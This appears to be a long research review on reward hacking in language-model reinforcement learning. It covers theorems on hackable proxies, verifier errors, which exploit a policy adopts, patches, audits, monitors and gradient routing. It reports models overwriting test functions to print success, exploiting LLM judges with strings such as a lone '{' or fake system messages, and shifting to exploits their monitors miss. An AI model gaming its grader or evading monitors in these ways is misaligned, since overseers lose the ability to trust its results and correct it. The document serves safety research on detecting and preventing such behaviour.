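Their main example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two. The pair of proxy and true reward is therefore hackable. If the owner patches the proxy by adding a point for the bedroom, the new pair is unhackable, provided the robot always makes a definite choice of rooms. The patched proxy leaves out only the kitchen, and cleaning the kitchen can make up for at most one other room left dirty.

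The repair fails if the robot can choose at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half of the time and never cleans anything else. It averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the owner's measure. Another policy cleans the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time, so it averages 0.4 on the proxy and 1.4 on the owner's measure. The worse policy again scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an *open set*, which is roughly a region where every action probability can vary a little in any direction. On such a set, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem also applies to the set of policies with nearly the best proxy score, because that set contains an open set too.

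A patched reward is still a proxy, so the theorem applies to it too. A patch that corrects only part of the ranking leaves at least one pair of policies in the wrong order. However, the theorem doesn't imply that training will find a new exploit, and the researchers write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The misranked pair may involve policies that training never reaches. It may also involve a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which is seldom a worry. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

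The definition also doesn't account for the size of the error. Even a trivial disagreement makes a pair hackable, so a patch could remove nearly all the harm an exploit causes and still leave a hackable pair. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether a patch is good or useless.

Language models also fall outside the theorem because the policies they can represent do not contain an open set in the theorem's sense. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of preceding text and next word, so it can't adjust each next-word probability independently. Skalse and colleagues only partly characterise infinite policy sets without an open set, giving one example that allows an unhackable proxy and another that does not.

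According to an earlier theorem, a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding a condition. Each policy can be described by a list of how often it takes each action in each state. If these lists, treated as points in space, all lie on a single line, the guarantee fails. This case is unusual, and the theorem's main conclusion still holds.

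A less strict definition may be more useful for judging a patch. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) says that reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a policy a lower true reward than a *base policy*, such as the model before reinforcement learning. By this standard, a patch succeeds if training no longer leaves the model worse than it started, even if the proxy still misranks some policies.

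### When do the remaining errors spread?

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study when exploits grow during training. RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) is a common name for training against an automatic checker. The paper divides responses into correct ones, *hacks* (wrong responses that the checker accepts) and rejected ones. It assumes that the checker accepts every correct response and does not change during training.

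Let h be the share of accepted responses that are hacks. For each group of responses there is a direction in which changing the model's parameters raises the group's probability fastest, relative to its current size. If s_C, s_H and s_R are these directions for correct, hacked and rejected responses, the hacked share grows exactly when

(s_H − s_C) · (s_H − s_C) × h + (s_H − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) > 0

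The first term, *hack bias*, is never negative. It is larger when hacks make up more of the accepted responses, because they then contribute more to each update. The second term, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, is positive when changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct ones. It can also be negative and outweigh the bias.

Two simple cases show what the condition means. In the first, honest attempts succeed or fail by chance, as in the worked model, and exploits always pass. Training can't reinforce the successful honest attempts without also reinforcing the failed ones, so s_C and s_R are equal and leakage is zero. Only the hack bias term remains, and hacks' share of accepted responses grows however small it is. In the second case, each group has its own parameter, so training can directly make correct responses more likely. The condition becomes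 2h − 1 > 0, so hacks' share grows only if they already make up more than half of accepted responses.

This suggests that a patch sometimes works even when other exploits remain. Closing the most common exploit lowers h, which weakens hack bias. The remaining exploits may then become less common if training can also teach the model to do the task properly, but they are likely to become more common if honest success is mostly luck. This extension of Moya and colleagues' result is tentative, because they did not model patches and a patch would also change the three directions.

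A growing share of hacks doesn't always make the model less accurate, because the total number of accepted responses may grow even faster. In simulations of simple one-step choices, the change in correctness depended on the initial share of hacks. When that share was 10%, both reward and correctness rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

#### A test with a small language model

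The researchers also tested the theory on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule. The checker tested only the last pair of the twelve-digit answer. Every prompt included a hint with the correct last pair but mistakes earlier, so copying the hint earned full reward for a wrong answer.

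| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the checker accepted | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct answers | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hacks as a share of accepted answers | 56.2% | 97.8% |

This took 20 rounds of training and only 320 sampled answers. All five repeats showed the same three changes, as did a second set of runs from a different starting mixture. But the researchers had trained the model to copy the hint before GRPO began, and hacks already made up more than half of its accepted answers. The experiment shows how fast training can amplify a known exploit. It had only one main exploit and no patch, so it doesn't test whether closing that exploit would have led to another.

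#### Finding errors that the checker accepts

Moya and colleagues also prove that developers can't detect hacks from the training record without other information about which answers are correct. The checker gives a correct answer and a hack the same reward, so the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. After a patch, a rising reward may therefore mean the model is improving or has found another exploit.

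Their remedy is to *audit* some of the accepted answers, that is, to find out whether they are really correct. Training then makes the audited hacks less likely. A further adjustment keeps this from changing the overall acceptance rate, so probability moves from hacks to correct answers. In the digit task, auditing every accepted answer raised correctness from 30.5% to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them, about 72 answers per run, raised it to 95.2%.

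A simpler version without the adjustment ended slightly higher, at 98.4% with full audits, but improved more slowly. After five rounds, it reached 65.6% correctness on a separate set of prompts, compared with 85.0% with the adjustment.

An audit can catch any kind of wrong answer, as long as the policy produces it and the auditor checks it, whereas a patch targets one known exploit. Audits could therefore help with a cascade, because developers would not have to guess the next exploit. The digit task was unusually easy to audit because a program had every correct answer. A physician might have to spend time checking a long medical answer, and auditors can make mistakes. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that audits cover essentially all the hacks the policy produces, though auditing worked in the experiment when it covered fewer of them.

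### Errors that do little harm

A checker can have many faults that never lead to an exploit. Shang and colleagues classify reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by how they affect progress towards the intended goal.

One kind of benign error gives an output too much reward but still less than the policy's initial average. Training generally makes such an output less likely. In the worked model, an exploit that earned 0.3 would become less common relative to honest work, which earns 0.4, so developers could safely leave the exploit alone. They would need to reconsider if a patch lowered the reward for honest work.

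Reward errors can also be benign when they affect outputs that the policy is very unlikely to produce. Shang and colleagues prove that if these outputs are rare enough at the start, wrong rewards for them barely affect training within a given time. In the worked model, an exploit with a reward of 1.0 and a starting probability of one in a billion would overtake honest work only at t ≈ 34.5, so a run that stopped at t = 20 would end before this happened. Their guarantee requires the outputs to be exponentially rarer as training gets longer, so an error that is harmless in a short run may matter in a long one.

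An error in the checker's scores can sometimes help training. Suppose a policy often produces mediocre outputs and seldom produces excellent ones. Training may reinforce the mediocre outputs so much that the policy stops improving for a very long time. Scoring those outputs too low can steer the policy towards the excellent ones. For the same reason, giving credit for partly correct answers can slow training when the model produces them much more often than fully correct ones. A patch that makes the checker's scores more accurate can therefore make training worse.

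Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, argue that a reward can produce very bad behaviour even when correcting it in a few situations would be enough to fix it. Their method trains a policy, collects preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, and uses them to correct the reward, mainly by lowering rewards that are too high. It then repeats the process. On simulated tasks known for reward hacking, it matched or beat the other methods they tried, including learning a reward entirely from preferences. So repeated repair can work when the errors are concentrated in a few places, but these tasks did not involve language models, and the results don't show whether a language model would run out of exploits.

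## What decides which exploit appears next?

In the worked model, an exploit's starting probability and average reward determined when it spread. Researchers can measure close equivalents of both in a real system. A policy's *propensity* for an exploit is how often it already produces the exploit. A checker's *false-positive rate* for an exploit is how often it accepts the exploit as a correct answer. Training can reinforce a behaviour only if the policy produces it and the checker rewards it. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that a checker's error rate affects training less than whether the policy can exploit the errors.

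Suppose a policy produces an exploit with probability 0.001 and GRPO samples 16 rollouts per prompt. The exploit then appears in 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%, of groups. Only about one group in 8,400 contains two or more copies, so when the exploit appears, it is usually in a single rollout. If that rollout passes and the other 15 fail, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9.

With 64 rollouts per prompt, the exploit would appear in 6.2% of groups. This fits *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which trained models on coding tasks with known loopholes and found that hacking took over sooner with more rollouts per prompt.

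### Measuring exposure before training

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which exploit a policy would adopt first. They used GRPO to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. The checker was another language model that compared each answer with the correct one. Such checkers sometimes accept nonsense, and the researchers collected 14 kinds from earlier work, including a lone "{", the phrase "Thought process:" with nothing after it, assertions that the answer is correct, and fake system messages telling the checker to approve.

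They measured each exploit's false-positive rate by submitting it as the answer to 471 problems. To measure propensity, they sampled 4,000 answers from the policy before GRPO began and counted how many were exploits of each kind. Each training step used 256 rollouts, so they calculated

exposure = 256 × propensity × false-positive rate

This is the number of rewarded copies to expect per step at the start of training.

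Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 answers to the candidate problems were exploits of these kinds. In a control run, Lyu and colleagues trained it for 300 steps against a checker that accepted "{" on 63% of problems. The policy hardly ever triggered this fault, producing 5 relevant responses in 76,800 samples, and it never took up an exploit.

To make exploits compete, the researchers had to plant them. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with exploits. Each exploit made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three starting policies so that every exploit appeared at every share. An exploit's propensity could then be high or low regardless of its false-positive rate. They did 33 runs with planted exploits against seven checkers, which gave 462 combinations of run and exploit. They also did three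 runs with no planted exploits.

### How well did exposure predict the winner?

An exploit took hold in 12 of the 33 seeded runs. Lyu and colleagues counted an exploit as taking hold when its share of the evaluation answers rose by at least five percentage points and stayed up at the next evaluation. The table shows how often each measure ranked highest the exploit that took hold first.

| Measure | Correct predictions out of 12 |
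|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 |
| Propensity alone | 2 |

In five of these runs, the winner had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate. No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. Even if the checker always accepted it, an exploit with a propensity of 0.001 would have an exposure of only 0.256 in this system, so on this evidence it would probably have stayed rare.

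Exposure has a smaller lead over the false-positive rate when the task is to separate exploits that took hold from those that did not. If one exploit of each kind is picked at random from the 24 runs with the four main checkers, exposure ranks the one that took hold higher 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the false-positive rate alone. Knowing what the checker accepts is enough to rule out most exploits, and propensity helps mainly in choosing among the rest.

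The most convincing test used six new runs with only two planted exploits each. Lyu and colleagues chose pairs for which exposure and one of the simpler measures predicted different winners, and recorded their predictions before training. Exposure predicted the winner correctly in all six runs. Here is one run from each pair.

| Run | Exploit | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Took hold at step |
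|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
| 1 | Claim of a proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| 2 | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| 2 | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
| 3 | Claim of a proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
| 3 | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

Exposure also roughly predicted when the first exploit would take hold. In the main runs, the step was about 280 divided by the exploit's exposure, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait. In the six new runs, exploits took hold earlier, at 62–73% of the predicted step, but still within the range the researchers had recorded.

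Timing is harder to predict when the training setup changes. In 325 runs on coding tasks, Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher initial hacking rate could take longer to start hacking in most of its rollouts. Hacking also depended on the learning rate and the order of the prompts, and it was worse when training went from easy to hard problems. They built a simulator of these effects from ten runs of a small model. For eight new training setups with a larger model, the simulator's typical error was 11.3% of the median time at which hacking took over. The simulator groups all hacks together, so it predicts when hacking will dominate but not which exploit will do so.

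Lyu and colleagues' evidence comes from one small policy, and the runs behind their 12 successful predictions share three starting policies. Planted exploits also made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in those runs, which is very unlike ordinary training. The six later runs provide better evidence because the exploits made up only 3–3.8% of the examples and each run had its own starting policy.

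#### Exploits need something to beat

All the successful exploits arose on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues ran 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. An exploit took hold on the hard problems in seven pairs and on the easy problems in none.

The difference follows from how GRPO compares rollouts. Early in training, the checkers that proved vulnerable accepted 19–23% of responses to hard problems and 61–67% of responses to easy ones. An exploit that passes 60% of the time therefore gets far more reward than average on hard problems and slightly less than average on easy ones. How often a checker wrongly accepts an exploit matters only relative to the reward the policy already gets. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

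### When one exploit closes or stops paying

Lyu and colleagues imitated a patch by repeating four runs with a rule that always rejected one exploit. In two of them, the rule blocked the exploit with the highest false-positive rate, and the exploit that had taken hold in the original run did so again. A developer who looked only at the checker would have chosen this patch, which would have left the main problem in place.

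In the other two runs, they blocked the exploit that had previously taken hold. Another took hold each time, only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had. In one run it was the exploit ranked second by exposure, as predicted. In the other, the predicted successor was the fake system message, which the checker accepted 30% of the time. But the checker also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary answers, so the message had almost no advantage, and the exploit ranked third by exposure took hold instead.

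These runs blocked the exploit from the first step, so they show which exploit the policy learns instead, but not what it does when developers close an exploit it has already learned. By then its propensities will have changed. In run 1 of the table, for example, the policy had stopped claiming to have a proof before the high false-positive rate for that claim could have reinforced it. Developers who patch an exploit in the middle of training would therefore need to measure propensities again.

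Exposure at the start also doesn't predict which exploit will replace the first winner. In run 2, "Thought process:" took hold ten steps after "{" and had replaced it by step 300, with no change to the checker. Once "{" makes up most of a group, the group's average reward is close to the acceptance rate of "{", about 0.69. "Thought process:" earns 0.86 on average, so it still has an advantage and keeps spreading. In the worked model, B could not overtake A because B earned less than A.

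A second exploit took hold in six of the seeded runs, and each time the checker accepted it more often than the first. The first exploit to take hold is therefore the one that earns reward fastest, while a later one must earn more per attempt and still appear in the policy's outputs. The sequences in these six runs were unpatched, because both exploits earned reward from the same unchanged checker. The researchers planted both exploits, so the runs show how one replaces another but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

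### Why propensities change during training

An exploit can spread because it often accompanies correct work. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen three-token phrase, and repeated the experiment with different phrases. Rare phrases that tended to appear in correct answers could become common, because training reinforced them along with the correct work, while those that tended to appear in wrong answers became rarer.

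Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern when they added a bonus for one superficial feature to a language model's grades. On instruction-following tasks, a bonus for particular words led to hacking at step 116 and a bonus for self-praise at step 478. Early in training, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise was less common. The link between a feature's early association with good answers and how soon it was exploited rests on six runs with different features and tasks, so other differences between the features may also affect the timing. In two further runs the model never exploited the bonus, and the researchers think this was because it so rarely produced the rewarded feature.

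Training on one problem also affects which answers a model tends to give on others. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems. The checker accepted one wrong answer to each problem, so its error rate stayed constant, but the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, wrong answers made up about 12.8% of accepted answers. After training, the average was 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer and 16.0% when all 64 shared one.

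The model used the same parameters for every problem. If the checker accepted "17" on one problem and rejected it on the other 63, the rejections made "17" less likely everywhere. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer mattered. The result is clearer for wrong answers accepted on few problems, which were suppressed, than for widely shared ones. With a shared wrong answer, ten repeats started at 12.8% and ended between 2% and 56%, five lower than they began and five higher. With a higher learning rate, all ten rose.

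Li and colleagues compared patches that removed the same number of checker errors and found that the model's true accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points. They recommend first repairing the errors that match mistakes the model already repeats across many problems.

### A policy that returned to hacking

Wu and Tang studied two coding models that abandoned one way of cheating and later adopted another. Code that ran earned a reward of 0.5, and passing all the tests earned another 3. The prompt never suggested overwriting the function that ran the tests. Wu and Tang divide training into three phases.

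| Phase | Approximate steps | What the policy did | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed hacking | 0–10 | Replaced the tests with its own | Its solution failed its own tests |
| Retreat | 10–25 | Tried to solve the problems | Few correct solutions |
| Rebound | From 25 | Replaced the tests with a message that they had passed | Full reward of 3.5 |

In one early attempt, the policy had to write a function that recognises when two strings are one edit apart. It added a test that wrongly treated "abc" and "abdc" as not one edit apart, although inserting a "d" turns the first into the second. Its own function failed the test, and the attempt earned only 0.5. By step 100, the replacement test function only printed a success message.

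The *rebound* is this return to rewriting tests, now with a method that works. It occurred in all five repeats with each model. To test whether a shortage of reward for honest solutions caused it, Wu and Tang changed the training in two ways. First, they replaced the hard problems with easy ones. Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never rebounded, while Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer of them and still rebounded. Second, they limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit in stages from 50 to 10, the rebound came progressively earlier in both models. This is good evidence that weaker reinforcement of honest work makes the rebound come earlier, because the limit didn't make the problems harder.

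It doesn't explain why the policy switched to a different method. Wu and Tang suggest that the policy learned what a passing output looks like by trying to solve the problems. Propensity and acceptance offer a simpler explanation. The policy often wrote its own tests at first, but this rarely earned the full reward. Printing a message may have been rare at first and spread because it always worked. Counting these messages in the first ten steps would help decide between the two explanations.

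The reward and the policy's access stayed the same throughout, so this is an unpatched sequence. It is a less clear example than the takeovers reported by Lyu and colleagues, in which both exploits earned reward.

#### The remedy

Wu and Tang's remedy, *Advantage Modification*, uses the model's internal activations to detect hacking. They wrote pairs of sentences, none about coding, that differed mainly in whether the speaker was taking a shortcut, such as closing support tickets without fixing the problem. They averaged the differences in activations between paired sentences to get a "shortcut direction", then scored each rollout by how far its activations lay along that direction.

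If z is the number of standard deviations by which a rollout's score exceeds its group's average, the more successful version of the method changes its reward r to

r × (1 − α × σ(z)) when z is above zero

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and α sets the strength of the penalty. Rollouts with below-average scores keep their original reward. GRPO then calculates advantages from the changed rewards.

For a successful hack with z = 1, σ(z) is about 0.73. If α is 1, the reward falls from 3.5 to 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest attempt that runs but fails. If α is 2, the reward falls to −1.62. This may explain why raising α from 1 to 2 cut Phi-4-mini's hack rate from 84.0% to 24.9%.

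The table shows the results with α = 2. Wu and Tang measured hack rates on new problems with the tests open to rewriting, and measured correct solutions with the tests protected.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacks | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacks | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests open, no remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Penalty from a language model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
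| Advantage Modification | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Tests protected, no remedy | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The remedy recovers most of the lost problem-solving ability, but protecting the tests works better where possible. Wu and Tang let the model edit the tests because this makes hacking easy to recognise, and they acknowledge that restricting access would usually be simpler. The hack rate counts only rewritten tests, so it would not detect a switch to another kind of exploit.

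### Different models take different exploits

Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that rejected every answer in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, as Ji and colleagues' medical policy did. OLMo3-7B instead added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. The checker had the same fault in both runs, so the difference must have come from the models.

Models also differ in how readily they use exploits that were absent from their training, even when they are about equally able to find them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen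 less than 5%.

Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request. The few exceptions included one in which both models learned to replace part of the program's functionality with a fake version. Contaminated training data may affect how models cheat as well as how often, since the models in *Countdown-Code* (2026) cheated differently depending on whether fine-tuning came before reinforcement learning.

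Qwen 3 models have learned to hack at very different speeds in different experiments. EleutherAI's smaller Qwen 3 models learned very slowly during reinforcement learning, but in *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite a test function within about 80 to 100 steps in every observed run. One possible reason is that the same exploit worked on every problem in that paper, whereas EleutherAI divided its problems among 26 types, so the policy had fewer chances to learn each one. Hacking learned through reinforcement learning can also carry over to new environments with a different structure, as it did after Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on varied coding tasks that allowed hacking.

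### Exploits that nobody has listed

Lyu and colleagues' method needs a list of exploits. To measure a false-positive rate, they need an example to submit to the checker, and to measure propensity, they need a way to recognise the exploit among the policy's answers. Their detectors would have classified a new kind of exploit as an ordinary answer. The researchers warn that larger policies may find exploits outside their 14 kinds.

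In a later study, EleutherAI tried to detect exploits that were still too rare to find by ordinary sampling. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-OSS 20B on exploits and had it write reasoning for coding problems. They gave the opening words of this reasoning to the model they were studying and had that model continue from there. They then corrected the exploit rate for how unlikely the model was to start that way on its own.

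At the first checkpoint, this method estimated a rate of about three in a billion, while direct sampling found about three in ten thousand. The trend was more useful, because by the second or third checkpoint it separated all six cases in which an exploit type later became common from ten in which it did not. The researchers point out that this was an easy test, since most of the ten came from models with no training on exploits. The models also learned by fine-tuning on examples instead of reinforcement learning.

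The estimates were too low because the method looked for deliberate cheating, and early exploits rarely looked deliberate. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of successful exploits had reasoning without words such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% later in training. A search for suspicious reasoning would therefore miss many exploits as they start to spread.

Developers can use these measurements to estimate which known exploit a model is likely to adopt and how soon. They can also estimate, with less confidence, which one would follow if they blocked the first. But the exploit that follows a patch may be one that nobody thought to measure.

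## What happens when the patch is a monitor or a penalty?

Developers can close some exploits, for example by protecting the test file so that no output can rewrite it. When they can't close an exploit, they may leave it available and try to keep training from reinforcing it. This requires a *monitor*, which flags any rollout that seems to contain an exploit. A monitor can be a keyword search, a language model acting as a judge, or a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations.

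Monitors miss some exploits, and may miss one kind much more often than another. Training can then move the policy from the exploits a monitor catches to those it misses, a shift called *displacement*.

### Penalties and filtering

A penalty lowers the reward of a flagged rollout, while filtering, or *screening*, excludes the rollout from the update. Suppose GRPO samples eight rollouts for a hard coding problem. Five honest attempts fail, one honest attempt passes, and two rollouts pass using different exploits, A and B. The monitor flags only A, and the penalty cancels A's reward. The table shows the resulting advantages.

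| Rollout | No monitor | Penalty | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each honest failure | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.63 |
| Honest success | +1.29 | +1.73 | +1.58 |
| Exploit A, flagged | +1.29 | −0.58 | No update |
| Exploit B, missed | +1.29 | +1.73 | +1.58 |

The penalty directly makes A less likely, while filtering makes A rarer only if other behaviours take over its share. Both methods also raise B's advantage, much as removing A helped B in the worked model. They raise the advantage of an honest success just as much, but most honest attempts fail.

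### When the monitor's errors are random

Wong, Engels and Nanda tested both methods on the coding task in which Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite a test function. In their first experiments, they trained the model for 200 GRPO steps on 992 LeetCode programming problems and ran each setup three times. Without a monitor, the trained model hacked 79% of the time on new problems.

The most accurate monitor in the workshop paper *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) ran every answer against the real tests, so it made no mistakes. With this monitor, penalties kept hacking near 0% and filtering kept it to 0.9%. Both methods also produced models that solved more problems than one trained with the loophole closed, which surprised the researchers. The paper concludes that such measures are a viable way to control reward hacking. The result is encouraging because it shows a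 penalty can remove an exploit without making the model worse at its task. However, developers who can run the real tests on every answer could use those tests as the checker instead.

Filtering may have left some hacking because the monitor flagged only answers that both overwrote the test function and failed the real tests. Correct answers that overwrote the function kept their reward, and attempts to overwrite it became more common during training.

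To imitate worse monitors, the researchers reversed some of the verdicts at random. With a penalty and a monitor that was right 90% of the time, one run in three still ended in frequent hacking. The rewards suggest why. A passing answer earned 3.5, a properly formatted failure earned 0.5, and the penalty was 3. An exploit that the monitor caught nine times in ten therefore averaged

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

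If honest attempts pass with probability *s* and the monitor wrongly flags one in ten of them, their average reward is 0.5 + 3*s* − 0.3. This equals the exploit's average of 0.8 when *s* is 0.2. The model solved about 20% of the training problems before training, so honest attempts and the exploit earned about the same average reward at the start. A penalty of 4 would lower the exploit's average to −0.1, but it would also punish wrongly flagged honest answers more heavily.

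At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with filtering solved 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than those trained with penalties. But four filtered runs ended with hacking above 20%, compared with one penalised run. When a monitor discards most of the rollouts, the few exploits it misses can make up much of what remains.

Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a hacking rate of 40–60%, so a single run could change an average a lot. A probe that was about 80% accurate during training prevented hacking in all three penalised runs, a better result than the simulated monitor achieved at 90% accuracy. Three runs are too few to tell whether the probe was better.

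### When the errors follow a pattern

In the follow-up paper *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran each setup ten times for 400 training steps. All the unmonitored runs ended in hacking, and so did most runs with penalties from a probe or a language model judge. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did as well as the real ones or better, even though the real monitors had been at least as accurate before training.

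A real monitor's errors follow patterns, so some forms of an exploit may escape detection nearly every time and earn the full reward. If the errors were random, every form would have the same chance of escaping.

The earlier probe may have worked because it was trained on answers to the same kind of coding problem, while the standard probe in the follow-up was trained on other tasks. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on exploits from the coding task itself, it suppressed hacking again.

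A backup monitor may not help much if its errors resemble the first monitor's. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30–34% on the same policies.

Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking, but with the strongest, which was scaled to the monitor's score, the policy ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs. Easier problems also reduced hacking. When the model could solve 49% of the training problems at the start instead of 20%, only 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking. Lyu and colleagues similarly found that exploits took hold on hard problems but not on easy ones.

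Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance, although an improved judge came very close in a medical chat task. They also cite earlier evidence that training against a monitor of a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning less informative.

### Displacement in six small environments

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, studied displacement using monitors with blind spots they had designed. They trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, on six simple tasks. Half the prompts in each task allowed an exploit, and the monitor detected only some forms of it.

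| Task | Exploit | What the monitor missed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase once | Repeat it several times | Repeats with other words between them |
| Add two numbers | Add words such as "indeed" or "actually" | Answers without "indeed" |
| Sort a list | Copy the unsorted list | Copies with extra marks, such as commas |
| Answer questions about objects | Add words such as "indeed" or "actually" | Answers with only "indeed" |
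| Answer questions about cities | Add words such as "indeed" or "actually" | Answers without "indeed" |
| Answer questions in a given persona | Add flattering words | Flattery without "beautiful" |

In the task about objects, a correct answer earned 1 and each rewarded word added 0.1. Without a monitor, the policy often used both "indeed" and "actually". When the researchers penalised flagged answers, it consistently used "indeed", the only rewarded word that the monitor did not flag. Across the six tasks, policies trained with penalties or filtering kept hacking, but almost always in ways the monitor did not detect.

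Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and monitors for which penalties would fail. Their results show that displacement can happen, but the researchers did not measure how often it happens in practice.

#### The same effect in a larger model

The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on the arithmetic game from *Countdown-Code*. The model must combine a list of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It returns both its solution and the code that tests it, which allows three exploits. The model can replace the test with one that always passes, remove the rule about using each number once, or replace the problem with an easier one. The monitor caught every case of the first exploit but no cases of the other two.

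Without a monitor, the model replaced the test in most of its answers. With a penalty, it stopped replacing the test but removed the rule in about 26% of answers, up from 1.6% before reinforcement learning. The monitor's output showed none of this hacking. The size of the penalty made little difference.

The penalty applied from the first step, like the blocks in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, so this is not quite a patch-driven sequence. The penalty also gave limited protection on other tasks. On LeetCode problems where the model could see and edit a test, the penalised model wrote the expected answers directly into its code 28.8% of the time, compared with 31.2% for the model trained without a penalty and 8.8% for the model before reinforcement learning.

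*Countdown-Code* reports a better result for penalties in the original version of the game, where they brought hacking below 20% while honest performance continued to improve. But those penalties were based on whether the model had actually hacked, whereas the monitor in the later study detected only one of three exploits.

Together, these experiments explain why accurate monitors produced such good results for Wong and colleagues. A penalty works well when the monitor catches every form of hacking often enough that it earns less reward than honest work. If the monitor nearly always misses one form, a larger penalty on the others does not reduce the reward for that form. Developers therefore need to know how often their monitor catches each form, since a high average can hide one that it never catches.

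### How gradient routing works

Ward and colleagues propose using the monitor to decide which parameters to update, instead of changing the reward. Their method, a form of *gradient routing*, tries to store the exploits in a part of the network that developers can delete. It works as follows:

1. The researchers freeze the original model and add two small sets of new neurons to every layer. They plan to keep one set and discard the other.
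2. The policy produces rollouts with both sets switched on. The checker scores them as usual, with no penalty.
3. The monitor flags some rollouts. Flagged rollouts update only the discard set, at double strength. Unflagged rollouts update both sets.
4. At the same time, the policy practises with the discard set switched off, usually on a related task without exploits. This is called *anchor training*, and it prepares the model to work without the discard set.
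5. After training, the researchers delete the discard set.

Flagged updates reach only one of the two sets, so their strength is doubled. Without the doubling, training would reinforce detected exploits less than undetected ones, and the monitor would act as a mild penalty.

They also change the advantage by comparing each rollout's reward with the mean of the unflagged rollouts in its group, while still taking the standard deviation from the whole group. In the earlier example with eight rollouts, exploits A and B would both get an advantage of about +1.48, so the policy would gain nothing by switching from A to B.

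Unflagged exploits still update the keep set, so it isn't obvious why deleting the discard set should remove them. Ward and colleagues suggest three possible reasons:

- **The policy may never take up the undetected exploits.** A detected exploit that already earns most of the reward can hold the others back, as A held back B in the worked model.
- **Undetected exploits may cause smaller updates.** If the discard set has already made hacking likely in general, training has less reason to change the keep set.
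- **The discard set may absorb the updates.** If it already contains features useful for hacking, an unflagged exploit may strengthen those features instead of creating new ones in the keep set.

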